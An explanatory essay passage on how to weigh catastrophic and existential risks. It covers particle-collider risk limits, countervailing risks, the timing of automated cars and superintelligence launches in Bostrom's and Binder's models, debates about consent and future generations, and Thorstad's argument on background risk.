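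So far the size of the harm has stayed the same, but when a catastrophe would kill billions of people, even a single risk that looks too small to affect the total can be serious. In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, some people feared that it would produce a "killer strangelet", a speck of hypothetical strange matter that would convert everything it touched into more strange matter and eventually consume the Earth. Two groups of physicists, Busza and colleagues and Dar and colleagues, gave theoretical reasons why this would not happen and also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have hit the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, and astronomers don't see stars turning into strange matter at any significant rate. From the observed rate of exploding stars, Dar and colleagues calculated that the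 risk of a sudden catastrophe over the collider's planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million.

Few people would worry about a personal risk of 2 in 100 million. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, compares it with a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. But the collider would have put everyone at risk at once. For a world population of 6 billion, that risk comes to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit that Busza and colleagues derived from the Moon's survival was 1 in 100,000, which comes to 60,000 expected deaths.

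These figures are upper limits, so they don't mean that the collider was expected to kill 120 people. If current theory is correct, the true risk was zero. Kent leaves the theoretical arguments aside and asks whether the limits would have been reassuring on their own, as the physicists first suggested. That depends on whether it would be acceptable to run the collider if the risk were as high as the limits allow.

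Kent thinks the government should not have accepted a risk as high as the limit, a 2-in-100-million chance of killing 6 billion people. No government would have authorised the collider if it were certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, and the gamble is at least as bad as that certainty under two standard assumptions in risk analysis: that losing many lives is at least proportionally as bad as losing one, and that a gamble is no better than a certain loss of the same average size. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But rejecting the multiplication means giving up one of the two assumptions, for example by holding that the six-billionth death matters less than the first, and anyone willing to do that should say so openly.

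The physicists also misjudged how risk accumulates. Dar and colleagues wrote that their limit made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and at the limit the chance of at least one catastrophe over that many runs is about 63%. Busza and colleagues at first described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised such remarks, they removed them and said that the theoretical arguments were compelling enough on their own.

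People involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN also discussed a defence that Kent calls the argument of dominant risk, which holds that a new artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller, or much smaller, than the risks humanity already faces. One version is the "asteroid test". Kent puts the yearly chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity at between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 million, so an experiment would pass if its yearly risk were below about 1 in a billion. But a risk at that threshold means six expected deaths a year, and ten such experiments would together match the higher asteroid figure.

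Kent's main reply is that everyone now alive will very probably die within 120 years, and nobody thinks this excuses an industry that kills 10,000 people a year who never agreed to the risk, even if those deaths are hard to detect among the natural ones. This seems right, and excusing the industry that way would repeat the sheer size fallacy on a larger scale. Kent's weaker reply is that asteroids are a poor standard for unavoidable risk because people could learn to deflect them. Wiblin and colleagues report learning from Ord's book that no deflection method yet devised would work on an asteroid big enough to cause extinction. Kent does not dismiss the asteroid test outright, and says that many thoughtful people find some version of it reasonable.

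Kent's own suggested limit also relies on a comparison. Britain's radiation protection board wanted the operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk to the people most exposed until it was below 1 in a million a year. The accidents it had in mind would typically kill fewer than ten people. If a 1-in-a-million chance of killing about five people is the most society should tolerate, the consistent limit for killing everyone is roughly 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year. Counting future generations would lower it to 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>. This shows that officials were applying very different standards to waste sites and colliders, but not which standard was wrong, and a rule that suits waste sites may be too strict for an experiment with other benefits.

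It is also doubtful that anyone could prove a risk to be so small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that the risk would be 1 in a million if it did. The overall risk is then at least 1 in a billion, even if the calculation gives 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>. A second argument would help if it could not fail for the same reason. Kent warns that theory and observation were not fully independent in the collider's case, because the limits drawn from the Moon's survival also relied on theoretical assumptions.

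### Which risk to cut, and what to get in return

A critic can accept this arithmetic and still object that knowing the total risk isn't enough to decide what to do. If the risk of catastrophe this century is 1%, we can't tell from that figure whether to spend money on protection against pathogens or asteroids, or whether a technology that would raise the risk to 1.1% is worth having.

Working out the total separately for each plan is a good answer to the first half of the objection. In *The Precipice*, Ord asks where an extra bundle of time or money would most reduce total risk, which depends on how easy each risk is to reduce as well as how big it is. Some evidence suggests that people choose badly when they look at the risks one by one. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million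 among projects against three independent disasters to maximize the chance that none of them happened. The participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive.

Suppose the chances of surviving two disasters are 4% and 40%. Raising the first to 9% brings the chance of surviving both to 3.6%, while raising the second to 80% brings it only to 3.2%. The second change sounds much more impressive, so it is understandable that people find such choices difficult. Elga and colleagues therefore suggest showing decision makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on overall risk. They tested members of the public, not officials, and used many risks far larger than any government is likely to face. Elga accepted in a later discussion that the effect is modest when every risk is below about 10%. In that range, ranking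 projects by how many percentage points they take off each separate risk gives nearly the same order as ranking them by their effect on overall risk.

The second half of the objection is harder to answer, because benefits are not part of the total. Ord himself has raised a version of this worry, according to the EA Forum. A technology such as AI might raise existential risk and also bring humanity closer to its potential, and a measure that counts only the risk would penalise it. People who judge by the total have to concede this, but they can still insist that anyone who wants the benefit should state the full risk that comes with it. Kent agrees that the knowledge gained from a collider might justify some risk, but adds that no benefit can make the risk negligible, and the public had heard only that it was negligible.

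According to a magazine interview from 1959, the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the first atomic bomb, would have stopped the project if the chance of setting off a global catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million. Kent doubts that any real calculation lay behind that number, and Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem at Los Alamos, thought Compton had made the number up and that it was far too high. In a world of about 2.3 billion people, that limit would have meant accepting some 7,000 expected deaths. Whether that was too many depends on what Compton thought would happen if the United States did not build the bomb and Germany did.

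## The case for comparing the future with and without the technology

Compton had two dangerous futures to compare, one in which the United States built the bomb and one in which it did not. Many decisions about technology also involve danger either way, because refusing a technology leaves people with the dangers it would have removed, and sometimes with new ones from whatever they use instead. Neither the relative increase in risk nor the added risk includes these dangers, so people who compare whole futures want to know the net change in risk.

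### Risks on both sides

The policy analyst John Graham and the lawyer Jonathan Wiener gave this view much of its vocabulary in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995). They call the danger that someone is trying to reduce the target risk, and any danger that rises as a result the countervailing risk. They sort the trade-offs by whether the harm is of the same kind and whether it falls on the same people:

| | Same people | Different people |
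|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

Reducing one risk can increase another in four ways. Risk offset occurred in 1995, when some women gave up the pill to avoid blood clots, became pregnant, and so ran a higher risk of clots. Chlorinating water is risk substitution, because it protects people from typhoid but slightly raises their risk of cancer. Building a taller factory chimney is risk transfer, because it spares the neighbours but sends the smoke to people downwind. Risk transformation occurred when farmers gave up DDT, which persists in food and wildlife, and many turned to insecticides that break down faster but are more poisonous to the workers who spray them. Transformation is the hardest of the four to judge, because different people suffer different harms.

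Graham and Wiener recommend that officials look for "risk-superior" moves, which reduce both the target risk and the countervailing risk, rather than leave dangers alone. The analysis also has to include a safety rule's good side effects, because counting only the bad ones makes the rule seem worse than it is.

### Cars slightly safer than human drivers

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared what would happen if regulators allowed automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with what would happen if they waited until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. They tried hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve. In nearly all of them, the early start saved more lives, sometimes hundreds of thousands more over the following decades.

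Suppose 40,000 people a year die on the roads, and automated cars that are 10% safer than human drivers take over half of the driving. Crashes of automated cars would then kill 18,000 people a year, but human drivers would have killed 20,000 over the same distance. Total deaths would fall from 40,000 to 38,000, even though a newspaper could truthfully report 18,000 deaths from the new technology.

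At that rate, waiting ten years for a better car would lead to 20,000 more deaths. Waiting would gain nothing if the cars improve at least as fast on public roads as they would in testing. Anyone who favors waiting has to show that an early start would cause some other harm. For example, a few shocking crashes might turn the public against automated cars for a generation. Automated cars would also transfer some risk from one person to another, because some of the 18,000 dead would have survived if humans had been driving.

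Automated cars are a fairly easy case because regulators can take a bad model off the road. A technology that could kill everyone may leave no chance to correct a mistake, so there is much more to gain from making it safe before launch.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares futures with and without superintelligence, which is roughly an AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. He thinks building it is more like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make. The patient might die during the operation. Without it, the risk of dying on any given day is small, but it accumulates, and the patient can expect to live only a few more months. If the operation succeeds, the patient gains many years in better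 health.

The disease in this analogy stands for ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence that worked as intended could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He also thinks it could lower other existential risks. His analysis takes a person-affecting perspective, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves future generations for later work.

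The simplest version of the model offers two choices: launch superintelligence now or never. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If everyone kept that death rate for good, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

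(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The general condition also allows for a change in the quality of life. Write *m*<sub>0</sub> for the yearly risk of death before superintelligence and *m*<sub>1</sub> for the yearly risk after a successful launch. If a yearly risk stays constant, the average remaining lifetime is one divided by that risk, so 40 years corresponds to an *m*<sub>0</sub> of 2.5%. Let *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> be the value of a year of life before and after. Never launching is then worth *q*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub>, and launching is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>. Launching comes out ahead if

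*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub> × *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*q*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>0</sub>).

| Years left without superintelligence | Years left after a successful launch | Value of a year after launch | Launching comes out ahead if *x* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | Same | 97.1% |
| 40 | 1,400 | Double | 98.6% |
| 40 | 60 | Same | 33.3% |
| 40 | 60 | Double | 66.7% |

The 97% threshold therefore depends on the centuries of extra life and on people valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom's later models include a discount of 3% a year, a common figure in economics. At that rate, 40 expected years are worth about 18 and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the threshold in the now-or-never model falls from 97% to about 44%.

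### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone the operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom's timing models assume that the risk of a failed launch falls each year as researchers make progress on safety, while people go on dying at the usual rate. If the risk starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the launch date that maximizes average remaining life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) ]

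years from now. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. These are some of the results, without any discounting:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 31 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
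| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years where this table has 31. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, found the error by recomputing the paper's table, and the formula also gives 31.

The recommended wait is longest when risk is high and progress in reducing it is slow. Fast progress soon makes the risk low enough to launch, and with no progress, waiting gains nothing. The 97% threshold explains the top right entry, where the optimal choice under the model is to launch immediately despite a 95% chance of killing everyone. Substantial risk can also remain after a wait. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, the optimal time to launch is as soon as it drops below about 19%.

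Bostrom then adds discounting, a better quality of life after launch, and diminishing returns, which means that a tenth extra century is worth less to people than the first. He concludes that these refinements don't overturn the basic pattern, which is true of much of the table, but some entries change a great deal. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best choice in the simple timing model is to launch now. With discounting at 3%, it is to wait 29 years. If the value of life after launch is then doubled, the best choice is again to launch now, and if diminishing returns are also added, it is to wait 4.4 years. A government using such a model would need to know which of these assumptions its citizens shared.

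In the more elaborate models, the rate of safety progress also varies. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after researchers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because they can then test the actual system and use it to help with the work. In these models, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, researchers run safety tests during the pause, and the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and delay if it keeps failing.

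Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or to the military, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

### State risk and transition risk

The surgery analogy involves two kinds of risk. A state risk grows with the time people spend in a condition, as the heart patient's does with each day of waiting. A transition risk occurs once, when people move from one condition to another, like the risk of dying during the operation. Waiting adds state risk, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the transition risk by more.

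Bostrom cites a simple rule for this trade-off from Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which looks at humanity's survival and not at individual lifespans. Suppose there is a constant yearly hazard *h* of extinction from other causes, and that a successful launch ends it. The chance that humanity is still there after *t* years is e<sup>−*ht*</sup>. If *p* is the risk of a failed launch at that time, the chance of coming through both dangers is

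e<sup>−*ht*</sup> × (1 − *p*).

Each year of waiting shrinks the first factor by a proportion *h* and raises the second as the launch becomes safer. Binder's rule is to wait as long as the chance of a successful launch grows by a larger proportion each year than the background hazard *h*. If the launch risk *p* falls at a constant proportional rate *r*, this means waiting until *p* reaches *h*/(*h* + *r*).

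Suppose the launch risk is 10% today and falls at a rate of 10% a year, and the background hazard of extinction is 0.1% a year. Total risk is lowest if humanity waits until the launch risk has fallen to 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, which takes 23 years. Humanity runs about a 2.3% risk of extinction from other causes while it waits, and then a 1% risk at launch. The total risk is about 3%, compared with 10% for launching today.

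Suppose someone uses an individual's risk of dying, which is 2.5% a year in Bostrom's model. Under the rule, the launch should then happen once the risk of launching is below 0.025/0.125, or 20%. That risk is already 10%, so the launch should happen at once.

| Yearly background hazard | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait, if it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 46 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 23 years |
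| 1% | 9% | 1 year |
| 2.5% | 20% | None |

The AI is equally dangerous in every row and safety improves equally fast, so the answer changes only because the background risk of death does. Waiting 23 years cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to about 3%, but it looks terrible for individuals when the background risk is 2.5% a year, because about 44% of the people now alive would die before the launch.

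The mathematics allows an analyst to switch between the two backgrounds. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic model of how people discount the future, notes that individual mortality and the risk of extinction lead to discounting of the same form. But background risk is defined as the risk of the same harm from other hazards, which limits the choice. Heart disease and old age belong in the background if the harm is the death of a person now alive, but not if it is human extinction, because people who die of old age can leave children behind.

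Even for individual deaths, 2.5% a year is too high for the next few years. Bostrom chose it because a constant risk of that size gives an average of 40 more years of life. But about 170,000 people die each day out of about 8 billion, which is slightly under 0.8% a year. Most people are far from old age, so their risk is low now and will rise later. At 0.8% a year, Binder's rule gives a wait of about three years in the same example. That is still short, but Bostrom's constant rate overstates the deaths during a short delay about threefold.

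The rate of safety progress is even harder to estimate because, as the economist Li Gan notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan also counts the AI models already in use as a source of state risk, so developing AI more slowly means more months of exposure to that risk. The danger of each step to a stronger model stays the same unless someone uses the extra time for safety research. In Gan's main scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of permanently losing control of it. The risk falls to 8% if a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI at the original pace, even if that research is only just productive enough to keep within Gan's limits on danger and delay. The company's customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. Because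 the scenario relies on a forecasting group's judgments, it shows how much the productivity of safety research could matter but doesn't measure that productivity.

A frightened government might also launch sooner than humanity as a whole should. If it expected a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, it would wait one year under the rule instead of 23. Binder concludes from this that a safety technique everyone shares could increase total risk if it made a launch safe enough to be worthwhile for such a government but still too dangerous for humanity. But self-interest can also favour caution. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states and finds that above a certain level of catastrophic risk, a state serves its own interests best by pausing.

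### People who do not exist yet

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations. The omission is surprising because Bostrom's earlier work helped make them central to the study of existential risk. Many living people care about what happens after they die. One LessWrong commenter suggested that if earlier generations had reasoned the same way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

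Bostrom replied in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not defend the person-affecting perspective as the correct one. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that working out what each part implies is useful. He also argued that governments behave more as if they served their current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That seems right about governments, but it is possible to give future people less than equal weight and still give them some. Someone who gives each future person a hundredth of the weight of a living person would still see extinction as far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

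A LessWrong commenter tested how much a little concern for future generations would change the results of Bostrom's model. When the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay in Bostrom's model is eight months, which gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If people were willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations, they would wait 11 years and still expect to live for 1,008. By the formula in Bostrom's paper, the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. So even people who care mostly about themselves could reasonably accept a much longer delay.

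The same commenter noticed that the now-or-never model assigns the same value to two different offers. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people are certain to die and the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Although most people would find the second offer monstrous, the first is worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the second leaves survivors who can have children.

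Bostrom answered that the model shows only that, given its assumptions, life expectancy goes up at any risk below 97%. It was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and it leaves out matters such as fairness and diminishing returns. He added that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a risky technology, even when the expected deaths are equal. Anyone who quotes the 97% as Bostrom's recommended limit is therefore misrepresenting the paper. But the paper's table of thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", so the misreading is partly Bostrom's fault.

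### Whose operation is it?

A heart patient decides whether to have an operation, and if it goes wrong, only the patient dies. With superintelligence, a few companies or governments would decide for everyone. Häggström points out that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. Requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban. Häggström admits this may be too much to ask, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for a chance to live to 1,000.

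Replying to a similar complaint on LessWrong, Bostrom said that one can analyse the trade-offs to inform a decision, whoever makes it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, since a surgeon's estimate of the odds is useful to a patient who is free to refuse. But a favourable result doesn't entitle anyone to launch the technology, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even if the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy.

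Consent matters even more because people's interests differ. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better than it suits the young and comfortable. He argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should therefore favour an earlier date. A healthy 20-year-old would bear much of the added risk to benefit people who might not live to see a later launch. This is partly what Graham and Wiener call a risk transfer, and it can't be seen in an average over the whole population.

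### Other ways to live longer

The surgery analogy also assumes that no other treatment is available. Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggested several, including ordinary medical research, narrower kinds of AI, and cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope that later doctors can revive them). If any of these worked, people could have much of the benefit without the transition risk. This would lower total risk by reducing deaths from ageing and giving researchers more time to work on AI safety.

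Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would be a good reason to wait longer, but he doubted it would come soon, because anti-ageing research has been slow and very few people sign up for cryonics. His paper says that if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years. But it treats this as a variation on the main models and doesn't estimate how likely it is. One commenter objected that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail but barely examines an assumption that could change the answer just as much.

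The gains from superintelligence are also uncertain. The models assume that a successful launch gives everyone a longer life, although the rich might keep the treatments for themselves. They also leave out futures worse than death, such as a few people using an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else. In the working paper, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. The LessWrong version has "plausible" instead, which better describes what the models establish.

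Cheaper and safer medicine would also narrow the gap between the background risks with and without superintelligence. If doctors cut a person's annual risk of death from 2.5% to 0.25% without superintelligence, the best choice under Binder's rule in the example with a 10% launch risk would change from launching at once to waiting about 14 years, even for someone who cared only about people now alive.

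## Whether high background risk lowers the value of reducing one risk

People cured of one disease will still die of something else, so the value of the cure depends on how much longer they live. The fourth view of existing hazards applies the same reasoning to human extinction. On this view, preventing one catastrophe achieves less if another is likely to follow soon.

### Curing cancer and curing smallpox

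When Keyfitz (1977) wrote *What Difference Would It Make if Cancer Were Eradicated?*, cancer caused 18% of American deaths. A cure would have prevented about 350,000 deaths in the first year, but many of the people saved would have reached the ages at which heart disease is common. Using death rates from 1964, Keyfitz calculated that ending cancer would add only 2.265 years to the life expectancy of American men, or about 3%. Keyfitz thought it went too far to say that a cure merely changes which disease kills people, because the benefit depends on how soon the other disease kills them.

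In 1760 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli tried to work out whether a government should inoculate everyone against smallpox by giving them a mild case to protect them from a severe one. *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation* (Gosztonyi, 2021) describes his calculation. Smallpox caused about one death in 13, or 8%. Without it, life expectancy at birth would rise from 26 years and 7 months to 29 years and 8 months, a gain of almost 12%. In this case, the disease's share of deaths understates the benefit of eliminating it.

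Dividing the average gain by the share of people who die of the disease shows why, because it gives the gain for each person saved. Each person saved from smallpox gained about 40 years, because most victims were children. CDC's *United States Life Tables Eliminating Certain Causes of Death, 1999–2001* (2013) puts an American's chance of dying of heart disease at 31% and the average gain from eliminating it at almost four years, or less than 13 years for each person saved.

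The gain from reducing one risk can also grow when other risks fall. According to Canudas-Romo, people in the United States lost more years of life to cancer in 2000 than in 1970, even though death rates from cancer had fallen. In Japan, *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy* puts the gain from ending cancer deaths at about two years in 1965, and at 3.84 years for men and 2.76 for women in 1995. Part of the rise occurred because cancer had become more common among old people in Japan. But someone saved from cancer can also expect to live longer when fewer people die of strokes and infections.

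### Overlap within a century and between centuries

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* discusses the same effect for existential risks. Suppose humanity faces an independent 10% risk of extinction and removes it. If there are no other risks, the chance of survival rises from 90% to 100%. If other risks have a combined 80% chance of causing extinction, it rises only from 18% to 20%. The gain falls from ten percentage points to two because another catastrophe would usually have killed the people saved from the first.

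This overlap is slight when all the risks are small. Elga calculates that if the chances of surviving two hazards are 90% and 99%, a small improvement in the first adds only about 10% more to the overall chance of survival than the same improvement in the second.

Thorstad considers a much larger overlap, between the risks in one century and those in all later centuries. A background risk of 1% per century hardly affects the value of removing another hazard this century if we count only this century. But if that 1% recurs forever, humanity can expect to last about a hundred centuries and has almost no chance of lasting a million years.

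### A year of life for 50 cents or 1,000 dollars

Thorstad's example is an estimate that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie published in 2017. They imagined a $250 billion programme that lowers the risk of extinction from biological causes, such as engineered pathogens, by 1% of its existing level. They assumed that extinction would cost 10<sup>16</sup> years of life, which is what ten billion people would live through in a million years. If the biological risk is 0.5% per century, their formula gives a cost of $0.50 per year of life. (Thorstad's table says $5.00 for this case, apparently by mistake.)

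The estimate leaves out everything else that might destroy humanity during those million years. Let *b* be the biological risk per century and *r* the total risk, and suppose that both stay constant. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives is then (1 − *r*)/*r*, or 1/*r* − 1. Ten billion people live 10<sup>12</sup> years of life in a century. If the programme lowers the total risk to *r* − 0.01*b* in every century, it adds

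10<sup>12</sup> × [1/(*r* − 0.01*b*) − 1/*r*] = 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.01*b* / (*r*(*r* − 0.01*b*))

years of life. Thorstad doubts that anything people do today could lower risks thousands of centuries from now. If the programme works only in the present century, it adds 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.01*b*/*r* years. With *b* at 0.5%, the costs per year of life are:

| Version of the estimate | Total risk of 20% per century | Total risk of 1% per century |
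|---|---|---|
| Original, ignoring other risks | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Programme works in every century | $200 | $0.50 |
| Programme works in this century only | $1,000 | $50 |

The first two rows match at 1% by coincidence. At that level of risk, humanity can expect to last about a hundred centuries instead of ten thousand, but the programme protects people in all of them, whereas the original estimate included only one century of protection.

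Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per year of life for the best global health charities. At $1,000 per year of life, the programme costs ten times as much as the charities, but many governments would still consider it a bargain because they value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also give much lower estimates of the biological risk. Using those estimates, and assuming a total risk of 20% and protection for one century, the programme costs between $35,000 and $3.1 million per year of life.

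### When the share of the total is the right measure

The general rule comes from Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023), which builds on a model of Ord's. Let each century that humanity survives have the value *v*, and let the risk *r* be the same in every century. The future is then worth

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, that is only four times the value of a single century. At 0.1%, it is 999 times.

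If humanity survives this century, it gains *v* plus a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which adds up to *v*/*r*. An action that lowers this century's risk by an absolute amount *d* raises the chance of that gain by *d*, so it is worth

*d* × *v*/*r*.

Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth one century if the total risk is 1%, and a twentieth of a century if it is 20%.

If the action removes a proportion *f* of the total risk, then *d* is *f* × *r*, and the value is *f* × *v* whatever *r* is. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth only one extra century. A higher risk means there is more to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly.

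For a single hazard with risk *a*, a proportional cut *f* lowers the total by *f* × *a*, if the risks are small enough to add. Its value is

*f* × *v* × *a*/*r*.

In this model, completely removing a 1% hazard is worth half a century when the total risk is 2%, and a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. The hazard's share of the total is the right measure here because the total determines how long humanity will last if it survives the hazard. Dividing a thousand new deaths by the toll of heart disease, by contrast, only obscures how many people died.

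Thorstad also lets later centuries become more valuable, as they might if the population grew. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 4.5*v* when the risk per century is 20%, and 49,950*v* when it is 0.2%. Growth raises this value in both cases, but by far more when the risk is low.

People who want more work on existential risk usually argue that the risk is high, which on these assumptions weakens their case. Ord had made broadly the same point in *The Precipice*. The argument concerns the value of the work. It doesn't imply that feeling hopeful makes anyone safer, although Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) could give that impression.

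### A time of perils

One objection is that background risk may not stay the same. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations go through a dangerous period between inventing powerful technologies and learning to control them. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, on which existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

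He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can expect a long life if they survive, so it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever happens today, so that person might do better to enjoy the time left.

Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and much lower afterwards, and let *S* be the value of the safe future that follows. Cutting this century's risk by a proportion *f* is worth

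*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *f* × *r*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N* − 1</sup> × *S*.

The first part is never more than *v*. The second can be enormous, but it shrinks with every extra century of danger. With *r* at 20%, a 10% cut in this century's risk has these values:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
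| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 27*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

How long the danger lasts matters much more than how high it is today, and if it is short enough, a high level of risk today doesn't weaken the case for reducing one risk. If only the current century is dangerous, everyone who survives it reaches safety. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is then worth the same whether today's risk is 5% or 20%, and cutting it by a tenth of its level is worth more when the risk is higher. If the danger lasts two centuries, a 20% risk in the second lowers the value of a one-point cut in the first by only about a fifth.

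Thorstad considers three reasons to expect the risk to fall. The first is that humanity will become wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope, but Thorstad finds little explanation of how wisdom would make people thousands of times safer. Global cooperation, for example, would give a country with 5% of the world's people at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as it has now. Second, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that rich societies will spend more on safety because further consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most people who fear extinction blame new technology. Even safety technology can be dangerous, since anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also deflect one towards it. The third reason is that humanity may settle other planets. This would protect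 it from asteroids, but Thorstad sees no reason why a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a hostile AI or an engineered pathogen that had killed everyone on Earth.

These objections seem sound and make several routes to safety look doubtful, but they don't address the one that several of his critics rely on and find most plausible. Advanced AI might bring civilisation under a single authority that could manage all the other dangers, perhaps permanently. *High risk, low reward* sets this possibility aside in a footnote as too difficult to settle in one paper. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, likewise claims only that the arguments that don't appeal to AI are too weak.

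### Not knowing the risk

A second objection is that nobody knows *r*, and assuming a constant risk is the wrong way to represent that ignorance. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, starts with the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. If that rate never changed, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting another 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the true rate is at most a tenth of Stern's. Suppose Stern's rate and a tenth of it are equally likely. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is then about 18%, the average of almost zero under the higher rate and 37% under the lower one. Using the average of the two rates instead would give only 0.4%.

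Uncertainty therefore makes a long future much more likely than a single middling estimate suggests. But in the constant-risk model, it doesn't make a proportional cut in risk more valuable. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century at either rate, because a lower rate means a longer future but less risk to remove today. The cut is worth far more only if risk is high now and low later, so uncertainty about whether risk will fall helps Thorstad's critics.

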